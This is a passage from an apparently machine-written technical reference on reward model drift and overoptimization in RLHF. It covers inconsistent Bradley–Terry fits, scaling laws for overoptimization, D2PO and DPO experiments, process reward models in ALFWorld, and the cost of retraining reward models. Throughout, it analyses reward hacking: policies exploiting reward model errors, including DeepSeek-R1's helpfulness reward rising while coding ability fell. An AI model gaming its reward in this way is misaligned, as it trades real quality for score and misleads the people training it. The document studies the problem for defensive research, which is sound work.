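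The line would score perfectly at every stage on a test of new answers of 50 to 150 words, and the mean reward it assigns rises steadily, so neither figure shows the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore advise teams to judge the policy by independent tests and to look for answers with unusually high rewards that other evidence doesn't support.

The line fails by ranking answers backwards. A reward model can also lose its ability to tell the policy's new answers apart. *MetaRM* (2024) tries to repair this form of drift.

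### The best parameters depend on the policy

More labels on the starting policy's answers would not correct the line. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general argument. Let loss(θ; π) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers that policy π writes. Let θ° be the parameters that minimize this loss for the starting policy, and θ* those that minimize it for the current policy π_i. By the definition of a minimum,

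loss(θ°; π_i) ≥ loss(θ*; π_i)

Collecting more labels on the old answers brings the reward model closer to θ°, but training the current policy requires θ*. The reward model is therefore an inconsistent estimate, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value however much data it uses. The policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and steps.

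In the length example, θ consists of an intercept and a slope. If answer lengths span 100 words around an average of m, the line through the endpoints has a slope of (200 − m)/20,000, which is 0.005 when m is 100, 0 when m is 200 and −0.005 when m is 300. A million more labels on answers between 50 and 150 words would leave the slope at 0.005.

The two losses in the inequality can be equal, so the inequality alone doesn't prove that a fixed reward model gets worse. The proof also requires that the model class, the set of all reward functions the network can represent, exclude the true reward. If the class contained the true reward and people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, that reward would minimize the loss on every policy's answers, so the parameters learned from old answers would stay correct. If the reward model in the length example were a parabola instead of a line, three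 exact labels would recover the true formula at every length.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model generally cannot represent the reward behind human choices exactly. They illustrate the consequences with a small artificial task, in which each action is a point on a square and the true reward rises and falls across it, about six times in one direction and nine in the other. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, too simple to reproduce that surface. It ranks the starting policy's actions well, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward improves at first and then declines. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in a task built so that the reward model cannot represent the true reward, but it does not show how far this condition holds for large reward models.

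### Large reward models

Capacity is less of a limit for a network with billions of parameters. Leike, Krueger and colleagues note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a model with enough capacity and unlimited data "from the right distribution" could learn the correct reward, in the extreme case as a lookup table. Even so large a network may be simpler than the human judgements it must imitate. Ackermann and colleagues reproduce this gap in their language-model experiments by training small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stands in for people.

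A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, however large the model is. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that wrote the training answers, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

In one example, three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but by two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a cycle that no set of scores can express.

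Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores instead reproduce each answer's average win rate against the training policy's answers. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, each wins half its comparisons and all get the same score. If it writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 62% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 38%. The fitted scores are about 0.48 for C, 0 for A and −0.48 for B.

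Training on these scores moves the policy towards C. But B beats C two times in three, while the old scores imply it would do so only 28% of the time. A reward model refitted to a policy that writes C 80% of the time would give the highest score to B, which the old model scored lowest.

It is uncertain how often real preferences are circular. Researchers have long debated whether individuals have circular preferences, and the example shows that a group can have them even if no individual does. Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one a person would prefer. Its predictions don't depend on the policy if it has unlimited data, but they still can when data is limited.

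This objection doesn't apply to reward models trained on right-or-wrong labels, as many reward models for mathematics are. Each answer has its own label, so the form of the reward doesn't prevent a large enough classifier from representing which answers are right. The classifier can still get worse as the policy changes, because it learns from a finite number of answers.

### Answers missing from the training data

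A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a finite sample from the starting policy can miss the rare ones. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward models on 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, a sample of that size has about a 0.06% chance of containing one. Reinforcement learning can later make that kind of answer common. The training labels don't constrain its score, so a reward model that scores it 5 fits the data as well as one that scores it −5.

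Even when the model class contains the true reward, small errors can grow outside the training range. Suppose the reward model is a parabola fitted to labels at 50, 100 and 150 words, and the middle label is 0.02 too low. Between 50 and 150 words, no prediction is wrong by more than 0.02. At 400 words, extrapolation multiplies the error by 35, so the prediction is 0.7 too high. The fitted curve peaks at 247 words instead of 200.

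The damage is much milder than with the straight line. More old data also helps here, because independent errors in the labels average out. With 100 times as many labels, the typical error at 400 words would be a tenth as large. Whether to buy more labels on old answers therefore depends on which problem a team has. The team can't tell from accuracy on those answers, because both reward models do well on them.

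Drift can also occur without any unfamiliar answers. Casper and colleagues observe that if confident answers are more often correct in the base model, a reward model will learn to reward confidence. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers sound confident, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A reward model that scores only tone ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Once training has made every answer sound confident, tone no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and the figure falls to 50%, even though each individual answer resembles many in the training data.

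### Optimization favours overrated answers

Reinforcement learning selects answers by their learned reward, so it favours those that the reward model overrates. In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs are not selected according to the model's errors, so if the model overrates some and underrates others, the errors partly cancel.

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate how strong this selection is. The policy that maximizes the average learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model is

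π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

An error of e in an answer's score therefore multiplies the answer's probability by exp(e/β), relative to a correctly scored answer of the same quality. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 in most of their smaller runs. At that value, overestimating a score by 0.1 multiplies the answer's relative probability by 7.4, and underestimating it by 0.1 divides it by 7.4.

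Suppose a reward model overrates half of a set of equally good answers by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1. The reference model produces both kinds equally often, so the average error is zero. After optimization, 98% of the policy's answers are overrated and the average error is +0.096. An evaluator who tested the reward model only on the reference model's answers would find no bias.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct its direction. In the length example, suppose the starting lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25, so that about 95% fall between 50 and 150. The formula then gives the optimized policy an average length of 100 + 3.125/β words. At β = 0.05 the average is about 163 words, and the line still ranks 98% of the policy's pairs correctly. At β = 0.02 the average is 256 words, and the line ranks almost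 every pair backwards. The best β is about 0.031, but a team that uses the line can't determine this from the labels on the starting policy's answers.

Ideally, a reward model would be accurate on answers the policy has not yet written. Leike and colleagues explain that this accuracy matters because the model should both attract the policy to good behaviour it has not tried and keep it away from bad behaviour. They say it is unclear what a principled solution would be.

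Leike and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues fully trained a reward model for Atari games, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward from the frozen model kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can correct the flaws the agent finds in the reward model.

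### Training reward and policy together

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers addresses drift. In the length example, a newly fitted line has the same slope as the true quality curve at the policy's average length. If a team refitted the line after every small update, training would bring the policy to 200 words and stop there, because the slope at that length is zero.

If the team refits less often, the policy overshoots. Once answers average 300 words, a line fitted only to the new answers slopes downwards. It ranks those answers correctly but gives a 50-word answer 1.94, when its true score is 0.44. The new reward model is as wrong about short answers as the old one was about long ones, and training on it pushes the policy back towards short answers. Casper and colleagues describe choosing the interval as a balance between relabelling so often that information in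 the existing labels is wasted and relabelling so rarely that the policy reaches regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Joint training also has a risk that a fixed reward model doesn't, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy then generates the reward model's next training data. Casper and colleagues warn that features with overestimated rewards become more common in this data, while those with underestimated rewards disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they become hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

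Labelling new comparisons fails as a correction because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment. A comparison can help correct this only if one answer opens with a compliment and the other doesn't. If a share s of the policy's answers open with one, this is true of a share 2s(1 − s) of random pairs. In 1,000 new comparisons, about 500 are informative when s is 50%, 20 when it is 99%, and two when it is 99.9%. If every answer has the compliment, its contribution to the score cancels from the loss, just as the per-prompt offset does, so labelling more pairs doesn't lower the compliment's score.

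Underrated answers are even harder to recover. If the reward model scores an unusual but correct proof method too low, the policy uses it less, and labelers see fewer examples of it. Once the policy stops using the method, no new on-policy label can show that the low score was wrong. A fixed reward model can also eliminate the method, but its old training data remains as evidence. A team that replaces the old answers in the training data with new ones loses that evidence.

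The danger grows if the new labels don't come from an independent source. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can collapse into "shared shortcuts". Changing the reward during training doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In writing tasks, *EvoRS* (2026) found that hacking increased both under fixed rewards and under a baseline whose rubrics changed during the run.

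Casper and colleagues nevertheless class these problems as tractable, meaning better methods could address them without abandoning learned rewards. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) targets the loss of alternatives with a method that measures how varied the answers in each group are and leaves out of the policy update any group whose answers have become too similar. This prevents such groups from narrowing the policy further, but it can't bring back a kind of answer that the policy no longer produces.

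## Measured decline of reward models during training

Researchers have two ways to measure whether a fixed reward model gets worse during a run. They can measure its on-policy accuracy at intervals, or they can check whether the learned reward diverges from a trusted measure of quality over time. The second method is less direct because it tests only the result of training on the reward model, and quality can fall for reasons other than drift.

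### Accuracy on fresh answers

*D2PO* measured on-policy accuracy on four tasks where a program can calculate the true reward. The policies came from OPT, a family of small open language models.

| Task | Gold reward | Policy size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | One point for each of 30 common words that appears in a 50-word answer | 125 million |
| Unique Nouns | Number of different nouns in 50 tokens | 125 million |
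| Contrastive Distillation | Log probability of the answer under a larger model minus that under a smaller one | 125 million |
| Math Expressions | Minus the number of edits needed to correct the worked steps | 1.3 billion |

The reward model was trained on 50,000 comparisons collected in advance and then frozen. During training, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored higher. The Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) algorithm then made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO used only the order of the two scores, so a badly scaled reward could not harm training.

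At intervals during training, the researchers sampled new pairs of answers from the current policy, discarded ties, and measured how often the reward model and the gold reward scored the same answer higher. This accuracy fell on most tasks, especially Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points was about 50%, no better than chance. The reward model and the gold reward were both fixed, so the fall must have come from changes in the policy's answers.

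A reward model's measured accuracy can also fall without drift, even if its errors grow no larger. As a policy settles on one way of answering, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and similar answers are harder to rank. Suppose the error in the reward model's estimate of the gap in quality between two answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model ranks 84% of pairs correctly when the true gap is 1, but only 58% when the gap is 0.2.

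*D2PO* also reports a run of the method it is named for, in which the reward model starts with about 1,600 comparisons and receives 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, all on the current policy's answers. This model's accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, while the frozen starting model often did worse on the same answers. Similarity between the answers is therefore not enough to explain the decline, because pairs that were too similar to rank would have defeated the updated model too. Nor did the updated model have more data, since it learned from at most 5,600 comparisons and the reward model that fell to chance had learned from 50,000.

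A reward model whose accuracy ends near 50% may still have been useful. On Math Expressions, where a perfect score is 0, DPO on the 50,000 comparisons without a reward model scored −17.1, while training with the frozen reward model scored −3.5. The reward model must have improved the policy considerably before it lost the ability to rank the policy's answers. On Word Collector, where the maximum score is 30, the scores were 6.9 without the reward model and 7.8 with it.

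This design can distinguish drift from changing preferences and from label noise, because a program supplies the true ranking of every pair. But results from a 125-million-parameter network that has learned to count nouns may be weak evidence about a large model that judges explanations. The most realistic comparison in *D2PO* used a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a strong public reward model as the gold reward. The updated reward model beat the frozen one early in training, though by less than on the small tasks. PRIME also compares frozen and updated reward models, on mathematics (see the section on updating).

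### Learned reward against gold reward

Leike and colleagues describe an early experiment that compared learned reward with true quality by training a new Atari agent from scratch against a frozen reward model. Every Atari game keeps its own score, so nobody had to label the agent's play. The learned reward rose while the game score collapsed, which shows that the optimizer was working and the reward model was at fault. The result does not show when the fault arose, because the new agent's play may have differed from the reward model's training data almost from the beginning.

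Conversations have no built-in score, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of dozens of runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. On 90,000 of these pairs, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy's scores, using PPO with no KL penalty, and scored its answers with the gold model as training went on.

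"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests optimization without any training, using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. From 100 answers, it chose one about a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it chose one about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are erratic, but their averages over many questions follow smooth curves that rise and then fall.

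Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Near the start, α drives the improvement. The term with β grows as the policy moves away and eventually outweighs it.

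The formula gives the position of the peak. Its slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance the gain is β d*. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is e times as far. Because the KL divergence is d², a policy has lost its whole gain when the divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

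Gao and colleagues found that one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. The next table uses invented values to show what this implies, with α = 0.6 throughout.

| β | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.24 | 20 | 1.08 | 148 |
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

Reducing β by a third raises the best achievable gain by 81% and increases the divergence at which that gain occurs more than sevenfold. A better reward model improves the final policy somewhat, but mainly it lets the team train longer before quality falls.

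For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues chose the formula R = d(α − βd) using data with n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

### Noise and distance

The two constants may also help diagnose a proxy's errors. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so the policy would improve less than its proxy score suggests but would not get worse. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting losses of this kind.

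A fall requires either less well-behaved noise or a reward model whose link to quality weakens as the answers change. Gao and colleagues expect this weakening, or drift, to explain most of the fall and most of β. Their example is also a reward model that learns to favour long answers. The explanation is plausible, but the curves alone do not establish it, because they record average scores and not the proxy reward models' accuracy on old and new answers.

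If the explanation is right, retraining should help, and the formula predicts by how much. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal parts, and training a new proxy at the start of each, adds β d log k to the gain. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.30, a single run to d = 7.4 ends with a gain of 0, while retraining once at the halfway point would give a gain of 1.54. This assumes that α and β are the same for each new proxy and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions to later work.

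In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending the run early would, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, so the stronger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two policy sizes, however, and expect the pattern may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

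The gold model replaces human judges, so any answer it wrongly scores highly counts as good. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two reward models, but not the gap between the larger gold model and the people it imitates. Both kinds of model also started from the GPT-3 series. If they share errors, the measured decline is too small, and Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not transfer. The gold model's labels were also cleaner than human ones because they never contradicted each other, whereas human labelers often disagree.

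### The effect of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but α and β followed no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain over the starting policy can never exceed

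σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the team allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of the possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the limit on movement caps the gain. When K is large, the data does.

Suppose p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 2.3 standard deviations, and going beyond a KL divergence of 2.6 cannot raise that maximum. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.2 standard deviations and the useful divergence is 8.7, so 500 times as many comparisons increase the maximum gain by less than a factor of two. Once the number of comparisons is large, doubling it adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the useful divergence. The KL limit should therefore be proportional to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

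The proof also implies that quality doesn't have to fall. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels. Under this proxy, any policy's average learned reward equals its average gold reward, so loosening the KL limit can't lower the gold reward, which rises and then levels off. A proxy that produces a fall must therefore overrate some answers, for instance by giving extreme scores to answers that its labels provide little information about. A reward model would avoid this form of miscalibration by giving such answers average scores.

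To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the larger datasets were also more varied. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached by best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the test doesn't establish which logarithmic form is right, although √(log M) did better with the larger proxies. Drawing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula reversed about a third of the preferences but reduced the variation explained only slightly, to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

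This adds to the earlier work a rule for data, a much larger gold model and a test with noisy labels. It adds no evidence on training, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed pool of answers by proxy score. Every answer came from the same reference model that generated the proxies' training answers, and 8,192 samples correspond to a KL divergence of only 8. The experiment therefore measures how well a proxy picks the best of familiar answers. It shows that a reward model's scores can stop being informative before the policy produces anything new.

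### Falls in quality from other causes

Quality can fall while the learned reward rises even without drift, because the reward model may have been wrong from the start. If a reward model ranks 40% of pairs correctly at both step 0 and the end of training, training on it lowers quality throughout, but its accuracy has not declined.

In that case quality would fall from the first step, but a peak followed by a fall can also come from an error that was there from the start. The hypothetical judge in the section on errors, for example, accepted wrong answers that included a claim to have checked the result. It treated each kind of answer the same way throughout training, but the kind it misjudged became more common. Labelling the starting policy's answers would have exposed this flaw before training, but it can't expose errors on answers that the policy doesn't yet write.

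The same hump can appear without a separate reward model. DPO can train a policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. The policy then serves as its own reward model, with an implied reward of β log(π/π_ref), the same log ratio that Yuan and colleagues use for step rewards. The policy writes no new answers during training, so no scorer has to judge unfamiliar ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. Each method was run with seven strengths of the KL penalty. They measured true quality as the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

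The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the data and got worse on the rest. Gao's formula, which includes a logarithm, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results do not show that Gao's is the right one.

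Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers that the comparisons leave unconstrained. Their smallest example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is at its minimum both when the policy writes A and B half the time each and when it always writes C, which nobody has labelled. This is related to drift, because missing labels cause the trouble in both cases. But in DPO the policy moves towards unlabelled answers without a frozen reward model scoring them, so a hump-shaped curve is not by itself evidence that such a model has lost accuracy.

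An experiment with step rewards shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent could take up to 30 actions per task. A process reward model of the same size learned to predict each action's eventual outcome from averages over recorded games containing that action. After step 400 of one run, the agent's task completion rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. ALFWorld's two evaluation sets have fewer than 140 games each, so the 12-point fall amounts to about 16 games.

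Choudhury says such hacking may occur because the policy moves too far from the games used to train the process reward model, or because that model was trained on too few games. He says the test controlled for the distance and examined the number of games, which was 10,000 in this run. By his account, the curve is evidence of an undertrained reward model more than of drift. His training method uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the one that played the recorded games, but the penalty only limits movement, so some drift may have contributed.

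Another of Choudhury's runs supports the idea that too little data caused the decline. With a process reward model trained on 10,000 games, an agent that started at 64% dropped to 32% and then climbed back. Noisy scores could explain the recovery, but a loss of accuracy as the policy moved away from the training data would not explain it alone. He then mixed the reward model's training targets equally with estimates from 70,000 games played by a second, moderately good policy. With this reward, the agent improved steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%.

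Drift still seems to matter over longer training. Choudhury attributes the plateau at the end of each round to the policy exploiting the process reward model beyond its training data. He retrained the reward model on the latest policy's games after every round, and the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Part of this gain must come from the additional training, but he did not run the original reward model for as long to measure how much.

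He also tried to detect the hacking without measuring success, by training several process reward models on different portions of the games. The rewards from all of them rose together, so a team watching for disagreement as a sign that the policy was exploiting one of the models would have been falsely reassured.

### Reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1

The evidence from the largest model is the hardest to interpret. In one of DeepSeek's tests for R1, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek treated this as reward hacking and therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's final round.

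This shows that the problem extends beyond small models and artificial tasks, and was serious enough to change how a leading company trained its main product. But Codeforces results are not a gold reward for helpfulness. Programming ability could have declined even if the reward model measured helpfulness perfectly, because the reward did too little to preserve that ability. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs, and its labels could have been a poor measure of helpfulness from the start. The reward model could also have drifted. To distinguish these explanations, a team would need new, trusted labels on late answers to general requests. If the reward model ranked those answers as well as it ranked early ones, drift would not be the cause.

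The 400-step limit works even when the cause of the reward model's decline is unknown, because shorter training gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors, whether old or new. The limit requires no new labels or second reward model, but the policy also learns less from whatever the reward model gets right.

### Runs without a decline

Some runs show little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no overoptimization when they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of widening it without limit. Three judges from earlier sections also showed no clear decline: the larger xVerify model in mathematics over 550 steps, the stronger judge in the medical rubric experiment, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model over 100 steps.

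These results suggest that a fixed learned reward need not fail within a few hundred steps. But the three judges had advantages that ordinary reward models lack. One compared each answer with a reference, another used a written list of criteria for each prompt, and the decision model was far larger than its policy. Each advantage makes the score depend less on superficial features that correlated with quality in the training data.

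The runs provide less evidence about longer training, because a run can end before quality peaks. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the table of invented values, d at the peak is 2.7 for the worse reward model (β = 0.30) and 7.4 for the better one (β = 0.20). If quality peaked at step 400 with the worse model, it would peak at about step 1,090 with the better one. A 1,000-step test would show a clear decline with the worse model and none with the better one, although the same formula describes both.

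Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare such results. A team that reports a stable reward model should also report how far the policy moved and whether the reward model was still as accurate on the policy's latest answers as on its first. Small proxies are also a poor basis for predicting early failure in large ones, because β fell steadily with size across the thousandfold range that Gao and colleagues tested.

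## What it costs to retrain a reward model

Retraining on the policy's latest answers is the direct remedy for drift, and DeepSeek gave its cost as a reason to avoid learned rewards for reasoning. One round has five parts. A team samples fresh answers from the current policy, labels them, fits the reward model to the labels, tests the new version, and swaps it into the running job. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, gives a formula for the cost of training a reward model:

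C = k · C_roll + e · k · C_train

Here k is the number of sampled attempts, C_roll is the cost of generating one attempt, C_train is the cost of training on one, and e is the number of passes through the data. The formula covers only sampling and training. It excludes labels, tests and swapping in the new reward model, which can cost far more.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a cost table for comparison with these amounts. It assumes that an H800, the Nvidia GPU DeepSeek used, rents for $2 per hour.

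| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table does not list labelling preference pairs or fitting reward models separately. The table's total is about 5% of the 2.8 million GPU-hours that, according to Lambert's RLHF Book, DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers, so each step took about 9.7 GPU-hours and each answer took about 68 seconds of one GPU's time, including generation, scoring and training.

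### Sampling and labelling

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, or 132,000 answers. Generating that many reasoning answers at R1-Zero's rate would take at most 2,500 GPU-hours. A team can avoid most of this computation by reusing answers from the policy's own training, which already generates 132,000 every 258 steps. The oldest of these answers would come from the policy as it was 258 steps earlier.

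The price of labels varies much more. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, estimates $0.30 for a simple human comparison and $0.67 for a difficult one. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, unofficial notes on a textbook chapter by Lambert, gives $1 to $10 for a human preference and less than one cent for an AI label. Neither is a strong source, and their highest prices for a human label differ by a factor of 15. At these prices, 66,000 human comparisons would cost between $20,000 and $660,000.

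Contracts give a better idea of what teams pay in practice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. Teams expect to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality and hope the model improves by week four or five. Buyers must book popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Data that doesn't fit easily into the training pipeline goes stale, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth probably never contributes to a final model.

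The delay in getting human labels can matter more than the price. R1's reinforcement learning took roughly 80 hours on 512 GPUs, so a weekly batch of labels would arrive after the run had finished. Keeping those GPUs idle for a week would cost $172,000 at DeepSeek's rental price, more than twice the cost of training R1. A team that depends on human labels therefore has a strong reason to retrain its reward model between runs instead of during them.

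AI labels remove most of this delay. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert says that synthetic data made post-training experiments cheaper and data collection far faster. DeepSeek had its general model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and averaged the verdicts. At one cent per verdict, the 66,000 pairs would cost $2,640. DeepSeek needed more verdicts than that because it discarded pairs whose scores differed by 1 point or less. Its prompt also had the model answer each question itself before comparing the two answers, which takes more computation than a one-word verdict.

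If DeepSeek-V3 favors answers with a certain flaw, relabelling with it trains each new reward model to favor them too. More expensive human labels are somewhat independent of DeepSeek-V3's errors, although people have biases of their own.

### Fitting

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of fitting its reward model, so the estimate below is this reference's own, based on DeepSeek's settings. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an added layer that outputs the score. About 37 billion of its roughly 660 billion parameters are active for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients.

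DeepSeek trained for one epoch, with at most 8,192 tokens per sequence. If every answer reached that limit, the number of tokens would be

66,000 × 2 × 8,192 ≈ 1.08 × 10⁹

and the number of operations would be

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 1.08 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰

An H800 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, fitting the reward model takes about 170 GPU-hours, or about 0.4% of R1's 41,000 GPU-hours. Renting that time costs $340, and the 512 GPUs that trained R1 would finish in 20 minutes. At 20% of peak speed, the fit would take twice as long and cost twice as much.

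The rule of six leaves out attention, the calculation that relates each token to those before it. The compute attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length, so it matters little for chat answers but a great deal for long reasoning. The last column adds an estimate of this compute, based on the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.

| Tokens per answer | Where the length comes from | GPU-hours, parameters only | GPU-hours with attention |
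|---|---|---|---|
| 1,420 | Average general example in R1's supervised data | 29 | 31 |
| 6,094 | Average mathematics example in the same data | 125 | 150 |
| 8,192 | Limit for the reward model | 170 | 215 |
| 32,768 | Limit for R1-Zero's answers at first | 670 | 1,400 |
| 65,536 | Limit for R1-Zero's answers later | 1,350 | 4,300 |

The helpfulness reward model scored general answers without their reasoning, so fitting it probably took closer to 30 GPU-hours than 170. The bottom two rows are upper bounds, since most answers end well before the limit.

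The total cost depends most on how often the reward model is retrained. Ackermann and colleagues call retraining after every policy update "computationally infeasible", and Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call retraining at each iteration "computationally prohibitive". For R1-Zero, adding a 150-hour reward model fit to every 9.7-hour step would make the run use more than 16 times as much compute.

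Retraining the reward model every 400 steps would have meant 25 fits of 150 hours each, adding about 4% to the cost of the run. DeepSeek already replaced R1-Zero's reference model at that interval. If every answer had reached the length limit, the same schedule would have added about 50%. Ackermann and colleagues found that infrequent retraining worked well in their experiments, where they trained the policy until it converged on the current reward model before fitting the next one.

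### Testing a new version

Running a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 takes little compute, but a good score doesn't show that a new version of the reward model is safe to use for training.

Measuring on-policy accuracy is a more direct check. To measure it to within about 3 percentage points, a team needs trusted labels for about 1,000 pairs of the current policy's answers. At $1 to $10 per label, that costs $1,000 to $10,000 for each new version. This check still can't reveal an exploit that the policy has not yet found.

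A trial run of policy training can reveal a flaw in the reward model, but 400 steps at R1-Zero's rate take 3,900 GPU-hours, 26 times as many as a 150-GPU-hour reward model fit. A smaller policy would need less compute, but it may miss flaws that a stronger one would exploit.

Together, these estimates give the cost of one round for a reward model of R1's size, with 66,000 pairs of average mathematics answers:

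| Part of the round | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Almost nothing if the team reuses the run's own answers, at most $5,000 otherwise |
| Labelling by AI | About $2,600 at one cent per verdict |
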